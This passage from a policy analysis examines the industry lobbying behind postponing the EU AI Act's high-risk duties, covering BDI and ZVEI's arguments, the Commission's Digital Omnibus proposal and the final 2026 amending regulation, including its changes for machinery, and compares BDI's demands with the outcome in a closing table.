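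There is little evidence on how many companies could have managed without standards. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI about how they were dealing with the planned standards. Such interviews can show where companies struggle, but not how common the problems are. The study also has links to the campaign for delay, because Kilian signed the Champions letter for the German AI Association and the head of Mistral, one of the companies interviewed, also signed it.

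The claim that industry caused the delay also lacks firm proof. JTC 21 told the national officials that the standards were highly complex, that consensus took time and that many experts were new to the work. In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith also cites the standards bodies' limited resources and a timetable that was tight from the start. Industry's heavy participation may have slowed agreement, but none of these accounts separates its effect from that of the other causes.

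Critics have had more success with their complaints about secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls for the standards to be developed more openly. This would help outsiders see who influences the standards, but the document does not establish who delayed them.

### Does product law already cover AI?

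BDI argued for moving industrial AI out of the Act on the assumption that product law can deal with its risks. ZVEI went further in its June paper, saying that the Section A laws already ensure health and safety whether or not a product contains AI, and that the Act adds work but little protection.

ZVEI's examples come from three of the twelve laws:

- **Machinery:** The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act define "safety component" differently, so the same part can count as one under one law but not under the other.
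- **Radio equipment:** The Commission had produced a draft in July 2024 on how the two laws fit together, and almost a year later it was still unfinished.
- **Medical devices:** A draft Commission document on the overlap contained about 40 questions. Manufacturers must manage risks under both laws, and have to work out for themselves what the AI Act requires beyond the existing standard for medical devices.

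These examples are good evidence that the laws fit together badly, but weaker evidence that product law already achieves what the Act is meant to do. Two laws can both require risk management and still address different risks. The new Machinery Regulation's rules on learning safety systems can support either side, since they show that product law can be adapted to AI but also that legislators thought the older machinery rules needed updating.

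ZVEI accepted that product laws might have gaps. It wanted AI-specific requirements added to them where necessary, provided these did not exceed the AI Act's. It also presented merging Sections A and B explicitly as an alternative to exclusion, while BDI's paper leaves unclear whether the two are alternatives.

Settling the question would require comparing the Act's requirements with each of the twelve laws and identifying what each law leaves out. ZVEI's paper contains no such comparison. The letter of 9 July does not discuss industrial products, so it leaves this part of BDI's case unanswered.

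The cost of double regulation is also unclear. ZVEI, citing a Commission study, says the conformity assessment of an AI product can cost more than €300,000, but it does not say what a typical manufacturer would pay or how much of the work product law would require anyway. Manufacturers that left the Act's scope would save only the cost of the work that product law does not require.

### Would delay help investment, and who would pay for it?

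The Champions wrote that a pause would send investors "a strong signal", but did not estimate how much investment it would bring. ZVEI's paper cites private investment in AI in 2023 of over $67 billion in the United States and $11 billion in Europe. The Act did not enter into force until August 2024, so its duties cannot explain that gap, although the prospect of regulation may have deterred some investors. ZVEI also cites research suggesting that widespread use of generative AI could add €330 billion to German value added, but this figure does not measure how much of the gain the Act would prevent.

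ZVEI's member survey is more direct evidence of uncertainty, as only 30% of the companies agreed that the Act increased legal certainty. ZVEI does not state how many companies answered, and the result does not show that companies cancelled investments.

The postponement has been in force only since July 2026, so reliable investment data are not yet available. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks were glad of the extra time, which shows relief but not new projects. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU mostly just gained time, even though Raposo shares much of industry's diagnosis and considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. If the demands themselves deter companies, a later deadline will change few investment decisions.

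Delay can also put companies that prepared early at a disadvantage. A provider that hired staff and documented its systems for August 2026 has already paid for work that a competitor can now put off. That work keeps much of its value if the requirements later apply unchanged, but less if legislators use the pause to weaken them. Neither the Champions nor the signatories of the July letter said how many companies had prepared. ZVEI's survey suggests that prepared companies were a minority in its industry, since most did not yet know how they would comply.

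The harm to the public is just as hard to quantify. The July letter's signatories argued that delay would weaken accountability and fundamental rights, but did not estimate how many people it would affect or describe a case that the high-risk rules would have prevented. Such evidence would be hard to produce before the duties began. Without those duties, rejected job applicants are also less likely to learn that a faulty system assessed them, so a lack of documented cases is weak evidence that delay is harmless.

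Some effects of the pause could also outlast it, depending on how legislators treat the Act's exemption for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. If they postponed that cut-off by two years along with the duties, recruitment software sold in the meantime could stay exempt for as long as its design remained largely the same. If they kept the original date, that software would have to comply once the pause ended. Neither letter mentions the cut-off.

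## The Digital Omnibus, BDI's response and the law that followed

The European Commission proposed a pause in its Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, four and a half months after its spokesperson had ruled one out. It gave much the same reasons as BDI had in July, including delays in setting up authorities and preparing standards, which it expected to raise compliance costs and slow innovation.

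### A countdown with a final date

The Commission did not simply propose later dates. It wanted the high-risk duties to begin once companies had enough support to comply with them:

1. The Commission would check whether support was available. This could include harmonised standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines.
2. If satisfied, it would confirm this in a formal decision.
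3. The duties would begin six months after the decision for Annex III uses, and 12 months after it for Annex I products.
4. If the decision came late or not at all, the duties would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

Companies could gain at most 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, and less if the Commission decided early. If it had adopted its decision on 1 March 2027, a seller of recruitment software (Annex III) would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, three months before the final date, and a lift maker (Annex I) from 1 March 2028, five months before. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to the software seller, because the final date would have come first.

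The countdown was also only loosely tied to standards. Since guidelines could count as support, the Commission might have started it while important standards were still missing.

### What else the Commission proposed

Most of the other changes were smaller. Providers that considered a listed system harmless would still have to document their reasons but would no longer have to register the system. Companies that had just outgrown small and medium-sized status would get some of the relief given to smaller firms, including simpler technical documentation. Companies would no longer be required to train their staff in AI, but the Commission and the member states would encourage them to do so. Makers of Annex I products would get more opportunities to test AI in real-world conditions.

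The Commission did not take up BDI's main demand on industrial AI. It kept Sections A and B of Annex I as they were and promised only guidelines on how the AI Act and machinery law fit together. It also kept the list of uses in Annex III and the duties for general-purpose models.

The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. The civil society groups had demanded an impact assessment in July, but the Commission did not carry one out because it considered the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no policy options worth comparing. This reasoning is hard to accept for the postponement. The Commission could have compared a shorter delay, a delay for products only, or temporary guidance with no delay, and each would have affected job applicants and manufacturers differently.

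### BDI's reply of February 2026

BDI replied in detail in a paper dated 23 February 2026 (Khubbeeva and Pühl, 2026). It called the postponement "a step in the right direction" but insufficient. BDI still wanted all high-risk duties postponed by 24 months, eight months more than the Commission's final date allowed for Annex III and 12 months more for Annex I. It also wanted a "corresponding" 24-month deferral of fines, but did not explain what this would add, given that authorities cannot fine a company for breaching duties that have not begun.

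BDI argued that companies would depend on up to 35 harmonised standards, and that implementing even one typically takes at least 12 months. It concluded that having six months between the finished standards and the start of the Annex III duties would delay products and reduce investment. The number of standards is weak evidence by itself, because BDI did not say how many a typical company needs, and companies can work on several at once. The 12-month estimate is more persuasive, because it means a seller of recruitment software needed its standards by 2 December 2026 to be ready by 2 December 2027, and most of them were still in development in late October 2026.

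BDI also doubted that the EU could pass the whole package before the original Annex III date of 2 August 2026. It asked the Commission to propose the new dates separately and Parliament to fast-track that proposal, as the EU had done with the sustainability rules in 2025. The rest of the package could then follow at normal speed.

### Did BDI reverse its position on standards?

In July 2025 BDI asked for deadlines linked to the availability of standards. In February 2026 it rejected the link the Commission had proposed and demanded "a fixed postponement date". It objected that the Commission could change the timing on its own, which would make planning harder.

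BDI's objection to a moving deadline reversed its earlier position. It had proposed starting duties 36 months after the standards, which would also have left companies without a calendar date. BDI did not explain the change.

BDI had good reasons to prefer its own version. Three years' notice is much easier to plan around than six months. BDI's rule would also have prevented the duties from beginning without standards, while the Commission's plan allowed this if guidelines had triggered the countdown or the final date had arrived. BDI's underlying aim was still more time with finished standards.

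However, BDI was partly wrong to write that the mechanism let the Commission "unilaterally trigger delays". A Commission decision could only have brought the duties forward from the final dates. The Commission could have withheld a decision, but it could not have postponed the duties beyond those dates.

### Transparency, fundamental rights and the definition of AI

The Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output as artificial, and deployers to disclose certain AI-generated content, such as deepfakes. The Commission proposed a six-month grace period for marking, for providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. BDI asked for 12 months, and wanted the grace period to cover deployers and newer systems too. It pointed out that the code of practice on these duties would not be ready before May or June 2026, a few weeks before the duties began. Under the Commission's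 proposal, a company launching a system in September 2026 would have had no grace period, though it would have had little more time to adapt than a company whose system was already on the market.

BDI also wanted to delete Article 27, which requires an assessment of how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. It argued that this assessment covers practically the same concerns as the one the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data. Article 27 binds certain deployers, mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and some insurance systems. BDI wrote incorrectly that it binds providers. The article also applies only to Annex III uses, so a machine builder would not have to do this assessment for the AI in its machines, and deleting Article 27 would have done little for industrial AI.

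BDI also wanted the Act to treat adaptivity as an essential characteristic of AI, a less prominent request that could have had larger effects. Adaptivity here meant that a system can adjust its "parameters or behaviour" to new data or surroundings. Many products contain models that stop learning before the products leave the factory. These products would fall outside the Act if adaptivity required continued learning, but almost every AI system would still qualify if it only required responding differently to different inputs.

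BDI's paper left out two of its demands from July 2025. BDI no longer asked to delay the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, though it still criticised the thresholds for systemic risk. It also no longer asked to exclude all Annex I products from the Act, only to merge Sections A and B of the annex. It still demanded that sector rules not go beyond the Act.

In a companion paper on the data and cybersecurity parts of the wider package, Heckler and Dose (2026) described the Digital Omnibus as "not the team bus we had hoped for", but not the small car BDI had feared either. They regretted that it left the Cyber Resilience Act unreformed and asked for that act to be postponed too.

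### From the negotiations to the final law

The Council adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026 and Parliament its position on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but disagreement over Annex I products delayed it, as a legal briefing on Mondaq reported.

In a BDI statement during the negotiations, deputy director general Holger Lösch called for "real relief for industrial AI" and asked the negotiators to exclude from the AI Act applications already covered by machinery law. BDI had returned to the idea of exclusion, this time for one product group. Lösch also warned against using the deadline extension to exert political pressure. The separate law that BDI had requested in February would have reduced this risk, because the new dates would not have depended on a compromise over machinery.

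The negotiators reached agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records its adoption by the member states on 29 June. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. BDI had been wrong that the ordinary procedure could not finish in time, but companies had no legal certainty until almost the last moment.

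The European Parliament and Council dropped the countdown and made the Commission's final dates fixed: 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. This gave BDI the certainty it had asked for, but not the 24 months.

The law also moved the cut-off for exempting existing systems from 2 August 2026 to the date the postponed duties begin. Recruitment software first sold in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design remains largely the same. According to the law's recitals, which explain its articles, the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. BDI had wanted that clarification in the articles themselves, where it would carry more legal weight.

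How widely the exemption applies will depend on how often providers redesign their software and which updates regulators consider significant. The August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities has not changed.

### How the law treats machinery

Parliament and Council moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, a change the Commission had not proposed. As a result, nearly all of the Act's provisions no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, but the rule for classifying it as high-risk still does.

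The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation itself through delegated acts, detailed rules that it adopts under powers granted by a law. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act. They must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as suitable data and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

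The machinery clause is stricter than the arrangement for cars, which has no deadline. It also covers several of a provider's duties, not just the qualities of the AI system. It does not mention the duties of deployers, such as a factory that uses a robot, and it does not set the ceiling on sector rules that BDI wanted.

On 2 August 2028, the AI Act's duties will begin automatically for lift makers, but machine builders will have new AI duties only if the Commission has adopted its rules. Parliament and Council each have two months to object, which they can extend by another two, so the Commission should finish by about April 2028 to leave time for a full four-month objection period. If it is late, the Machinery Regulation's requirements for self-evolving safety components will still apply, but they are narrower than the AI Act's.

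BDI wrote in *AI Act Omnibus*, its comment on the May agreement, that AI under the Machinery Regulation would "no longer be automatically classified as high-risk". This is misleading because AI in machinery was never automatically high-risk, and the Act's two conditions for high-risk AI in products still apply to it. If the robot's detection system met those conditions before, it still does, but the robot's maker now has to satisfy one law instead of two.

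### What changed for other products

The remaining eleven laws stay in Section A, so manufacturers of the products they cover must still meet the AI Act's requirements directly. But by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already protects people at least as well as a particular requirement of the Act. It can then limit that requirement for the products concerned, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. ZVEI had argued for relying on product law without making this detailed comparison, which the Commission must now make. How much relief medical device or toy makers get will depend on what the Commission finds.

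Parliament and Council also clarified the term "safety component". It covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, but not AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control. This largely confirms the two existing tests. A separate change helps some makers of radio equipment. If a product needs an outside check only because of interference or its use of radio frequencies, that check no longer makes the product's AI high-risk, provided neither issue affects health or safety.

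Notified bodies that already work under Section A laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 27 January 2028, about six months before the Annex I duties begin. They can use a single application for both laws only if the product law provides for one, a condition that BDI had asked legislators to remove. The law also kept the rule that can require a manufacturer to use a notified body when standards are missing.

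### Reactions to the result

BDI welcomed the new dates as realistic and said they gave companies "much-needed planning certainty". In February it had called a postponement to the same dates insufficient, so it probably approved more because of the fixed deadlines and the machinery change than because of the extra time. It warned that many sectors still faced overlapping rules, and said the relief would depend on how the new provisions worked in practice.

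Since the agreement, BDI has said it will press for industry's interests as the details are worked out. It has also suggested using the Commission's Digital Fitness Check, a review of the EU's digital laws, to find further rules to cut. It did not name any other product law that it wanted to move next.

The groups that opposed reopening the Act in 2025 doubted that the changes would stay small. The changes to the rules on machinery support their view, because Parliament and Council went well beyond the Commission's proposal. Elsewhere, they restored protections the Commission had wanted to remove. Providers must still register systems they consider harmless, though with less information, and companies must still support their staff's knowledge of AI. From 2 December 2026, the law also bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

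Raposo's criticism that the EU mostly gained time fits the high-risk requirements well. Apart from machinery and any exceptions the Commission later grants, companies will face largely the same requirements, 12 or 16 months later than planned.

The table compares BDI's main demands with the proposal and the final law. BDI made each demand in both July 2025 and February 2026 unless the table gives a date.

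| BDI's demand | Proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 more months for high-risk duties | Up to 16 months (Annex III) and 12 months (Annex I) | 16 months and 12 months |
| Fixed dates instead of the Commission's countdown (February 2026) | Countdown with final dates | Fixed dates |
| Separate, faster law on the dates (February 2026) | No | No |
| Merge Sections A and B of Annex I | No | Machinery moved to Section B |
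| No sector rules stricter than the Act | No | No |
| 12 months' grace on transparency, including for deployers and new systems (February 2026) | Six months on marking, for providers of existing systems | Four months on marking, for providers of existing systems |
| Delete the fundamental rights assessment (February 2026) | No | Kept, but deployers can reuse parts of their data protection assessment |
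| Simpler technical documentation for all providers | Extended to slightly larger companies | Extended to slightly larger companies |
| Exempt AI supplied within a corporate group | No | No |
| 24 more months for general-purpose AI duties (July 2025) | No | No |
| New systemic-risk thresholds for general-purpose models | No | No |
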